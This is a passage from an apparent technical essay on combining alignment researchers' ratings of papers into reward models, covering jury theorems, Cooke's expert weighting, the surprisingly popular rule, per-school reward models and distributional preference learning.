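A vote on the conclusion misses most good papers because a rater accepts a good paper only after judging both premises correctly, which happens 36% of the time. If half of all threat models are realistic and half of all results are sound, independently, both methods are right about 78% of the time. If both shares are 30% instead, the vote on the conclusion is right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the other method. However, a developer who rejected every paper would also be right 91% of the time.

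Voting on premises is therefore probably better for training, because the policy learns little about what makes a paper good from a reward that rejects nearly everything. Bovens and Rabinowicz also show that voting on premises is always the better way to be right for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake on either premise.

The method has weaknesses too. Raters who want to block a paper can vote against a premise they believe. The verdict can also depend on how the developer divides the question. For example, it could change if the developer splits "the result is sound" into "the experiment was well run" and "it applies to more capable models".

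### Why more raters from one school add little

The 75% figure assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which members of a school probably don't. Suppose the eleven raters come from schools of 4, 4 and 3, and that each school votes as one and is right 60% of the time. Any two schools form a majority, so the pool is right if at least two of the three are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

That is about 65%, the same as for three independent raters. If one school supplies six of the eleven raters, it decides every vote, and the pool is right 60% of the time.

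Secret voting would not make raters from the same school independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Suppose a school's main assumption has a 60% chance of being correct. If it is correct, each member answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, 15% of the time. A single member is then right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of eleven members is right 60.1% of the time. The extra raters cancel out personal mistakes but rarely those caused by a wrong assumption they all share. A majority of three raters, one from each of three such schools with independent assumptions, would be right 65% of the time.

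Raters from other schools help only if they are reasonably accurate. If the first school is right 60% of the time and the other two only 55%, a majority vote of the three is right just under 60% of the time. Adding the other schools with equal votes therefore doesn't improve accuracy, although weighting raters by accuracy could.

Measurements of AI judges show how large the loss can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on three sets of questions about short texts. Kohli converted the average correlation ρ between their errors into a number of effective votes:

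effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges. For the schools of 4, 4 and 3, each voting as a block, ρ averages 0.27 and the formula gives 2.95 effective votes. Kohli's nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes. On one dataset the panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps. A comparable figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

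Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be cases where they reasonably sided with a human minority. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence on other tasks, where ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Model family alone did not explain their shared errors. Similarly, researchers from different schools may share mistakes because they trained at the same places or read the same forum, so a developer shouldn't assume three schools provide three independent opinions. A panel of models standing in for the schools might be even less independent.

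### Learning how reviewers weigh criteria

Premises and conclusions are yes-or-no answers, but reviewers usually score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall score. Two reviewers can agree on every criterion and still reach different verdicts because they weigh the criteria differently. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning one formula for the whole community from its reviews. The formula f turns a reviewer's criteria scores into an overall score, and a higher score on a criterion can never lower the result. Their recommended version minimises

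Σ | yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ) |

where xᵢₐ contains reviewer i's criteria scores for paper a, and yᵢₐ is that reviewer's overall score. The sum covers every review.

Noothigattu and colleagues chose this version because it is the only one in the family of loss functions they studied that satisfies three axioms. First, if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, f must give it that score too. Second, if one paper's overall scores, sorted by size, are at least as high as another's at every position, f must not rank the first paper lower. Third, no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own views by lying. The axioms apply to a simplified case in which everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criteria scores. In that case, the method gives each paper its median overall score.

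Raters gain nothing by lying when their scores are combined by taking the median, but a minority's scores can also have no effect on the result. If six experimentalists give a theorem 5 and four theorists give it 9, the average is 6.6 and the median is 5. The median would still be 5 if all four theorists raised their scores to 10.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. The criteria were originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality. On a ten-point scale, the learned formula differed from reviewers' own overall scores by an average of 0.47. Using the formula to accept the same number of papers would have kept 79.2% of the 649 that the conference accepted. Noothigattu and colleagues think their selection is better because it reflects the community's opinion, but they had no independent measure of quality to check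 it against. The method makes reviewers more consistent, but it doesn't show that their shared standards are right.

Finding out where schools disagree could still help a developer. Suppose an experimentalist and a theorist both give a paper 9 for rigour and 3 for relevance to future systems, but the experimentalist gives it 8 overall and the theorist gives it 4. They agree on the paper's qualities but weigh them differently, so asking them to check the proof again would not help. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate formulas for combining such scores for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers, although they left open how to do so efficiently. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) tried separate formulas for different types of evaluator in a study of review quality. The separate formulas fitted the training data no better than a shared one, with an average error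 of 0.465 compared with 0.456, but the types of evaluator were not rival schools.

### Whether the schools judge a common fact

Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct answer exists. If one school counts a safer current model as success and another counts only a better understanding of future models, there may be no single correct answer for a majority to find. Coyne likewise thinks ratings cannot serve as evidence when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.

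The disagreement between experimentalists and theorists seems to be more factual than this objection implies. In the earlier example of the paper that halves deception in a current model, both schools can accept the result, and both want to prevent a catastrophe caused by a future AI. They disagree about whether such work makes that catastrophe less likely, and one of them is wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that voters who lose an election may accept the decision as legitimate and still think it mistaken. Alignment researchers often argue about each other's agendas in the same way.

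A developer can test how much of the disagreement is factual by giving both schools the same definition of success. For example, raters could estimate the chance that a method will halve deception in models released two years later. If their estimates converge, they probably interpreted the original question differently. If their estimates still differ, they disagree about a fact. If they agree on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes but rank the papers differently, they probably have different values. No jury theorem can settle a dispute about values, and some disagreements about preventing suffering or extinction are likely to be of this kind.

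Even where there is a fact, a majority vote helps only if raters are right more often than not. If each of eleven independent raters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are usually right can still be usually wrong when the evidence is misleading. Experiments on current models could mislead most experimental raters if future systems differ in important ways, as theorists expect, and untested assumptions could mislead most theorists if they don't. A developer can measure raters' accuracy only on claims that someone has been able to check, so it can't tell which raters are usually right about systems that don't exist yet.

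## Weighting raters by their track record

When raters' claims can be checked, a developer can give more weight to the raters who tend to be right. Risk analysts have long done this with Roger Cooke's classical model in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanic hazards. The model has a good record there, but in alignment research it would favour raters whose questions can be settled quickly.

### Cooke's classical model

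The analyst begins with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, while the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

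For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well an expert's intervals meet that standard. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula behind it:

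T = 2N · Σ sₖ · ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of answers that should fall in interval k, and sₖ is the share that did. T is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

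The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that interval k takes up. The analyst averages this over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information if calibration passes a threshold, and zero otherwise. The analyst chooses the threshold that gives the weighted panel the highest product of its own.

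Suppose three raters predict how 20 new training methods will score on an honesty test that runs from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each rater gives the same range for all 20 methods, with 50 as the middle number.

| Rater | Low and high numbers | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 52% |
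| B | 35 and 65 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 48% |
| C | 45 and 55 | 5, 5, 4, 6 | 0.00001 | 1.76 | 0.00002 | 0% |

Rater C gives the most informative answers, but the truth fell inside C's range only 9 times instead of the expected 18. A threshold of 0.05 excludes C, who would have had almost no weight anyway. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less, so a rater cannot make up for bad calibration by sounding confident.

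The weights are sensitive to single answers. If one method had scored 60 instead of 70, B's calibration would have been 0.62 and B's weight 69%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If all 20 methods were tested on one unusual model, its quirks could shift many answers in the same direction and make a well-calibrated rater look poorly calibrated. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions above carried as much as 12 independent ones, B's calibration would rise to 0.50 and B's weight to 64%.

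### Whether the weights improve predictions

Weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the panel on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question gives more weight to whoever answered it badly. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined estimate is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second,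 and the panel gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. If a head is removed instead, the weights reverse and the panel gives the missing head the same 32% chance.

Tests that split the questions into two larger sets have been more favorable to the model. Cooke used half the questions to predict the other half, and performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. According to Colson and Cooke, Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions in 33 newer studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weights won in 26, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

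Cooke took part in three of these four favourable analyses. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also criticises earlier comparisons for judging the methods by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that sets the weights. The 2017 and 2020 results use that product too. In the 49 studies, performance weights had slightly worse calibration on new questions than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) but scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower.

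A developer who needs a single reward value probably cares more about the panel's best estimate than about its range, and performance weights improve the best estimate less. Figures from Cooke and colleagues imply that an equally weighted panel's typical error was about 13% larger than a performance-weighted panel's. Asking experts for ranges made a bigger difference. A plain average of their middle estimates, which ignores their ranges, had a typical error 46% larger than the equally weighted panel's.

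### Seed questions for alignment raters

The most convenient seed questions would be about experiments that someone has finished but not published. For example, a rater could give low, middle and high estimates of how much a training method lowered a model's deception score. Raters could also predict whether a published result will replicate on a newer model, or which of two methods will do better on a set of benchmarks.

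Running experiments just to create seed questions would take a lot of researchers' time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each testing. At that rate, 20 questions would take over 2,000 hours. Automated agents like those of Chen and colleagues produce unpublished results with far less human time, but many of those results come from the same small model and the same benchmark, so they would not be independent. A developer would also have to exclude raters who had heard the results from colleagues, which is a particular problem for a company testing its own staff.

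### How well experts predict AI research

Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts in natural language processing to compare pairs of research ideas and say which idea in each pair had performed better on benchmarks. The topics included alignment. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and experts spent only about nine minutes on each, so they might do better on typical questions or with more time.

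Picking the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs used to measure accuracy. If five people each judged nine pairs by flipping a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts agreed with one another somewhat more than coin flips would, which lowers that figure, but the 60% still gives no reason to think that any expert deserved extra weight.

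If experts barely differ in accuracy, the weights are mostly noise. Suppose that raters' true accuracy at such questions averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 20 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of 11 points, so only about 17% of the variation in scores reflects skill. Each rater would need to answer about 100 questions for skill to account for half the variation, which would take 15 hours at the pace of Wen's experts. Economists who combine forecasts have the same difficulty, and a simple average often does as well as one with weights estimated from past errors.

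Experts might differ more in calibration than in their ability to pick winners. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed more than chance could explain. Wen's experts only chose between two ideas, without stating their confidence, so the study could not measure their calibration.

Language models may be better at this task. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the literature. The model was right on 64.4% of the pairs given to the experts and 77% of the full test set. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

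*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas, and suggests using them as reward models. It had not yet tested how much they help researchers choose ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiments from nine research environments. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in an environment raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27. When the model chose experiments for automated agents to run, that knowledge increased the best improvement the agents found by 15.8%.

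If models can predict measurable results better than experts, a developer has less need to ask experts for those predictions. Human raters would then matter most for questions whose answers can't be checked, where their record on seed questions is least informative.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

The main objection to track records is that they reward skill at one kind of research, because nobody can yet check claims about far more capable systems. Cooke's model has a similar problem wherever it is used. Colson and Cooke note that the quantities a study is meant to estimate rarely become known, so cross-validation only shows that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others. In alignment research, the seed questions would differ from the real ones more than usual.

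An honest theorist could get zero weight even with perfect calibration. If the theorist has no idea how the 20 training methods will score and gives 5, 50 and 95 every time, those numbers spread the probability evenly over the range. The theorist's information score is then zero, which makes the weight zero.

This could easily change what the policy learns to write. In the earlier example with equal numbers of raters from each school, the theorem beat the experiment by 7 to 6. If the seed questions gave the average experimental rater twice the weight of the average theorist, the experiment would win by 6.67 to 6.33, even though nobody had shown that the experimental school was right about future systems.

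Some seed questions would suit theorists better. A developer could ask them whether an unpublished conjecture has a known counterexample, or use Carlsmith's test with planted errors. But neither would show whether a theorist's assumptions fit any real AI.

Poor calibration is still a warning sign, because a rater who is very overconfident about experiments may well be overconfident about the future too. But overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, so a strict threshold could exclude all of a small school's raters by chance. If each of six theorists independently had a one-third chance of passing, all six would fail about 9% of the time.

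The developer can limit the damage by setting weights by topic, so that a rater's predictions about benchmarks affect only their weight on questions about experiments. One version of Cooke's model calculates information separately for each question, which lets experts reduce their own weight where they are unsure. But topic weights require enough seed questions for every topic, and the developer would have to fall back on equal weights for claims about future systems.

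A developer could also limit how much track records can change a school's total weight. If the experimental school starts with half the weight and cannot exceed 60%, the theorem in the example still wins, by 6.6 to 6.4. A cap of 65% would let the experiment win, so the developer's choice of cap would partly decide the research agenda.

Weighting only within schools avoids that choice. Each school keeps a fixed total weight, and its more accurate members get a larger share of it. This seems the safest use of track records, because it can reduce the influence of careless raters without using benchmark predictions to settle the dispute between schools. But a mistaken school also keeps its full weight, and the method may favour theorists who think like experimentalists. The weights can also become very concentrated. In 12 of the 33 studies, the version of Cooke's model with separate weights for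 each question relied on a single expert. Because one person could end up determining a whole school's contribution, a developer should limit each rater's share.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Other methods try to identify better-informed raters without an answer key. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

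Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. Yes therefore gets a smaller share of the vote than people predicted on average, so the rule picks no.

The same thing could happen in a pool of 16 raters judging whether a safety method works on a new model. Suppose ten say yes and predict that 90% of the pool will say yes. The other six have seen an unpublished failure, so they say no but predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 82.5%, but only 62.5% of the pool said yes, so the rule selects no, the answer the six gave.

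Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best answer the available evidence supports, if the group is large and its members reason in an ideal way. For a yes-or-no question, let a be the share of people who choose the correct answer, and let c be the share who would have chosen that answer if it had been wrong. People know a and c but not which case they are in, so their average prediction lies between the two:

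prediction = w · a + (1 − w) · c

where w is between 0 and 1. As long as the correct answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, a is greater than c. The actual vote for it, a, is then higher than the prediction.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. In the art study, a majority of professionals recognised a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000 only about 10% of the time, because most people assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap. The rule corrected for this by choosing a high price when it received only about 25% of the votes.

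The rule assumes that everyone knows how people would vote in each possible case. Rival schools of alignment research fit this assumption poorly because they disagree about what the evidence would look like if one of them were wrong. Six raters who share a mistaken theory could also believe that they understand something the others have missed, and predict that the majority will disagree with them. Their answers would look the same as those of the six who had seen the failure, so the rule would select their answer too.

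The rule also works only if people misjudge the vote. In the survey by Berg et al., alignment researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' priorities. If all 16 raters correctly predicted a vote of 62.5% for yes, neither answer would be surprisingly popular, so even small errors in the predictions would decide the result.

Raters could manipulate the rule by predicting little support for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more popular than predicted. They also acknowledge that the rule, like a majority vote, can fail when the evidence is misleading.

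McCoy and Prelec (2017) later used such predictions in a statistical model that can also favour a minority's answer, and *SP-Rank* (2026) provides a dataset of rankings and predictions of how others will vote. A developer could use these methods for questions where some raters probably know a relevant fact that others don't, such as whether an experiment has a hidden flaw. They are much less suited to deciding which school's view of future systems is right.

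## Separate reward models for each school, and rewards that keep the spread of opinion

Combining ratings into one score hides which schools liked a paper, no matter how a developer weights the raters. The developer can preserve that information by training a separate reward model for each school, or a reward model that predicts how much raters disagree.

### One reward model per school

The simplest method is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each school's comparisons. If the developer has to infer the schools from rating patterns, they can use the mixture of Bradley–Terry models described earlier.

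However, each model then learns from fewer comparisons, even about matters on which the schools agree. A hybrid avoids some of this loss. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes one for individual raters, which would also work for schools. The reward for rater or school h is

R(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of features that the model learns from everyone's comparisons, and w is a short list of weights that belongs to h alone. Each feature can be thought of as a criterion that people use when they judge an answer.

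Suppose the features are strength of evidence and relevance to future systems. An experiment scores 4 and 1 on these, a theorem scores 2 and 4, and a careless experiment scores 1 and 1. With weights of 1 and 0.25, the experimental school gives the three papers 4.25, 3 and 1.25. With weights of 0.25 and 1, the theoretical school gives them 2, 4.5 and 1.25. The schools disagree about which paper is best, but both put the careless experiment last. Once the features exist, fitting the theorists or a new rater would take few comparisons, because there are only two weights to determine. The hybrid's weakness is that new weights cannot add a missing feature. If theorists care about something that few other raters notice, the shared part of the model may never learn to detect it.

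### TIGER

*TIGER* carried out the whole process from separate ratings to separate policies, though with individual raters instead of schools. It used 400 research requests that people had submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI, in ten areas ranging from AI and biology to law and the humanities. Five language models produced 2,000 ideas, five for each request.

Five raters scored all 2,000 ideas. Two were PhD researchers, who scored each idea from −2 to 2. The other three were language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which gave each idea seven scores out of 100 for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The team then trained five copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B, each on a different rater's scores for 320 of the requests. For the other 80, they measured how often each copy put two ideas in the same order as each rater, leaving out ties.

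| Rater | Terra's reward model | Gemini's | Haiku's | PhD 1's | PhD 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each reward model predicted its own rater best, but sometimes only slightly, as when Terra's model beat Haiku's by half a point at predicting Terra. The team also chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on these same 80 requests. This gives each model an advantage at predicting its own rater, so the smallest differences mean little.

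The larger division is between people and language models. Each PhD researcher's reward model predicted the other researcher's judgments about 75% of the time, while Haiku's model predicted PhD 2's judgments less accurately than chance. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because only the reward models for the language-model raters received a literature review. The two PhD raters in an earlier pilot came from the team's own lab. If the same two people rated the full set, shared training could explain why their judgments were so similar.

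The team next trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, against each reward model. A separate model first rewrote every idea in plain language so that Qwen3-8B could not raise its reward just by sounding persuasive. Another model, the quality judge, scored the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each point below 4 reduced the reward by 0.25. The team also penalized excessive length and bad formatting, but not drift from the starting model.

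Each language-model rater compared ideas from its own policy with ideas from the other two raters' policies, as a test of whether the policies had learned individual tastes. The table shows how often, out of 30 requests, the rater preferred its own policy's idea.

| Rater | Against Terra's policy | Against Gemini's policy | Against Haiku's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | – | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini | 29 | – | 19 |
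| Haiku | 20 | 19 | – |

Raters chose their own policy's idea in 128 of 180 comparisons, or 71%. The reward models for Gemini and Haiku had been nearly interchangeable, yet each rater still preferred its own policy's idea in 19 of 30 comparisons. If both had chosen at random, their combined total would have reached at least 38 out of 60 only about 3% of the time. Training may therefore turn small differences between reward models into noticeable differences between policies. If so, two schools that agree about most existing papers could still get quite different research from their policies.

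The evidence from people is much weaker. PhD 1 preferred their policy's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce counts at least that high about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. The team did not report whether either researcher compared their own policy with the other's, so the study does not show that a person benefits more from their own reward model than from a colleague's.

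The team also had Terra compare ideas from the full system with ideas from versions that had parts removed. Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs against the version without the quality judge, 51 against the one without the personal reward model, and 45 against the one without neutral rewriting. The last result is close enough to half that it could be due to chance.

The quality judge, which was the same for all five raters, mattered more than the model of Terra's taste. Without the judge, the policy was trained mainly to please Terra, and Terra usually disliked the result, which looks like over-optimisation. A developer who gives each school its own reward model would probably need a similar safeguard, but rival schools would have to agree on what it penalises. A theorist might object to TIGER's judge, for example, because it took points off ideas that were hard to carry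 out or evaluate.

### A common core of judgment

A much larger study suggests that researchers in different fields share many standards. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists with recent preprints rated hypotheses that language models had written about the scientists' own research questions. The ratings covered novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing the scientists would be to adopt the hypotheses.

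Bao and colleagues trained one general reward model on the ratings from all fields and a separate one for each field. Averaged over novelty, feasibility and probability, the models predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher with the following accuracy:

| Field | General model | Field's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61% | 66% |
| Social science | 63% | 64% |
| Medicine | 66% | 64% |
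| Chemistry | 63% | 57% |

Field-specific models did slightly better than the general model in biology and social science, which had more data, and worse on average in medicine and chemistry. Bao and colleagues conclude that the fields share a common core of judgment but have some differences in taste, which a model can learn from enough examples. The chemistry result is good evidence for a common core, since ratings from biologists and other scientists evidently helped the general model predict chemists' choices.

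For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that when two reviewers compared the same two conference submissions, they agreed on which was better 61% of the time. The models did about as well as one reviewer does at predicting another, although the tasks were different.

Biologists and economists in this study never rated the same hypothesis, so their ratings could not conflict. The text also showed whether a hypothesis came from biology or economics, so the general model could apply different standards to each. In alignment research, by contrast, an experimentalist and a theorist from rival schools may give the same paper opposite scores, and a pooled model has no way to infer from the paper which of them is rating it.

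Bao and colleagues also gave the general model each scientist's own hypotheses as input, to represent that scientist's perspective. An ordinary pooled reward model lacks this information. The result therefore suggests another hybrid, in which one reward model learns from all the raters but receives a description of each one, but it does not show that a developer can safely ignore who the raters are.

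Whether schools need separate reward models also depends on what the raters are asked. Bao and colleagues trained the reward models on novelty, feasibility and probability, but not on willingness to adopt an idea. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for how highly they had rated those ideas. Rival schools might likewise agree fairly well about whether a study is feasible but disagree about whether anyone should do it. A shared model for feasibility and separate models for priorities could suit them better than separate models for everything.

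### What separate models cost

Splitting the data by school hurts small schools most. In Bao and colleagues' study, the chemistry model predicted feasibility ratings correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 59% for the general model. A school with four raters could easily end up with a reward model that represents its views worse than a pooled model would.

A reward model trained on fewer ratings also probably has more errors for a policy to exploit, so over-optimisation should begin sooner. Neither study measured how the amount of data affects when it begins. Every school would also have to supply its own ratings before and during training. At half an hour per plan, grading the 3,000 plans that Ye and Benton's smaller successful run started with would take six raters from one school 250 hours each.

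Scores from separate models also use different scales. In *TIGER*, the PhD researchers' scores ran from −2 to 2 and the language models' total scores from 0 to 7 after rescaling, while the quality penalties were the same for everyone. Losing one point therefore took away a quarter of the range for a PhD researcher's policy but only a seventh for a language model's. During training, the average reward rose by 1.13 for Haiku's policy and 0.57 for Terra's, yet Haiku preferred its policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's slightly less often than Terra preferred its own policy's. A developer has to put the schools' scores on one scale before comparing them.

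### Rewards that predict the spread of opinion

A developer can train one model to predict a range of scores for each paper, which avoids dividing the data. Suppose every rater gives one paper a 6, while half the raters give another paper a 10 and half give it a 2. Both papers average 6, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning. Their simpler version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each item, and assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

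P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until they make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Even with unlimited data, the predicted spread need not shrink to zero, because it represents disagreement between raters and not a shortage of ratings.

The agreed paper always wins against a third paper that everyone gives a 5. The contested paper wins half the time, but the formula gives Φ(1/4), or 60%, because a normal distribution puts most opinions near 6, where there are none. Siththaranjan and colleagues' other version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, so it can put half the probability on 10 and half on 2, which gives the correct 50%.

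Ratings with two peaks seem to be common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human raters in two datasets often formed clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often for answers on which people disagreed strongly.

However, comparisons alone may not reveal the spread. In the formula, a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4 predicts the same 60% as a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of each answer's quality. For alignment papers, a developer could ask raters to compare papers and also mark each one as poor, acceptable or excellent.

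Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the predictions to measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences in how people judge the same item. For models that predicted a mean and a standard deviation, r² was 0.89 for ratings of helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could treat a low value as a sign that raters are using different standards, even if nobody recorded who the raters were.

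The predicted spread can also change the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each chatbot answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. In the version that predicts a probability for each score, this reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer won from 32% to 13%. The share for the ordinary pooled reward was 25%. Accuracy about helpfulness stayed at 66%, two points below the pooled reward.

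That caution makes sense for harmful answers but could be a mistake for research. The contested paper's low score of 2 might come from raters who found a fatal flaw, or from a school that rejects the paper's assumptions. A cautious reward would treat both cases alike and steer the policy away from any idea that one school strongly disliked.

### Ensembles that match the raters' split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a small set of reward models, each of which has a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. In practice the match is only approximate, so they measure the average of

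(predicted share − actual share)²

over all pairs. If six experimental raters always prefer the experiment and four theorists always prefer the theorem, two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the split exactly. A single reward model that always sided with the majority would predict 100% instead of 60%, an error of 0.16.

Finding a perfect set of reward models can be computationally intractable, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept. They train the models one at a time, using the errors that the current set still makes to train each new model, and then readjust all the weights. On four public datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

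With this method, the developer does not need to know who gave each rating, but several people must rate every pair. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 ratings per pair. With so few, the observed split can be misleading. Four raters drawn at random from a large pool that splits 60 to 40 would divide evenly about 35% of the time.

The reward models in the set also may not correspond to real schools, because very different sets can match the same splits equally well. A developer who needs to know what theorists think still has to record who the raters are.

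A low average error can also hide the loss of a small school. If one rater in ten disagrees with the other nine on every pair, a reward that ignores that rater has an error of only 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views from a set without making its calibration much worse. They intend such removal as protection against views that most people would strongly reject, but in alignment research it could remove a minority school that is right.

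### The decision that remains

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of policies, one for each reward model. The system can show people an answer from every policy or combine the answers into one, choose the policy that matches a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the pick is random, the experimental school's policy would write 60% of the papers. In the earlier example, training on a pooled reward with the same split of raters produced experiments 98% of the time. But the 60% still depends on who was in the pool, and choosing a policy to suit the user could give each researcher only work that confirms their views.

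*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that methods designed for diverse preferences can still lose that diversity if they finally select one target. A developer who trains one policy on several schools' scores has to choose a rule for combining them, and reasonable rules disagree about the two papers with an average of 6:

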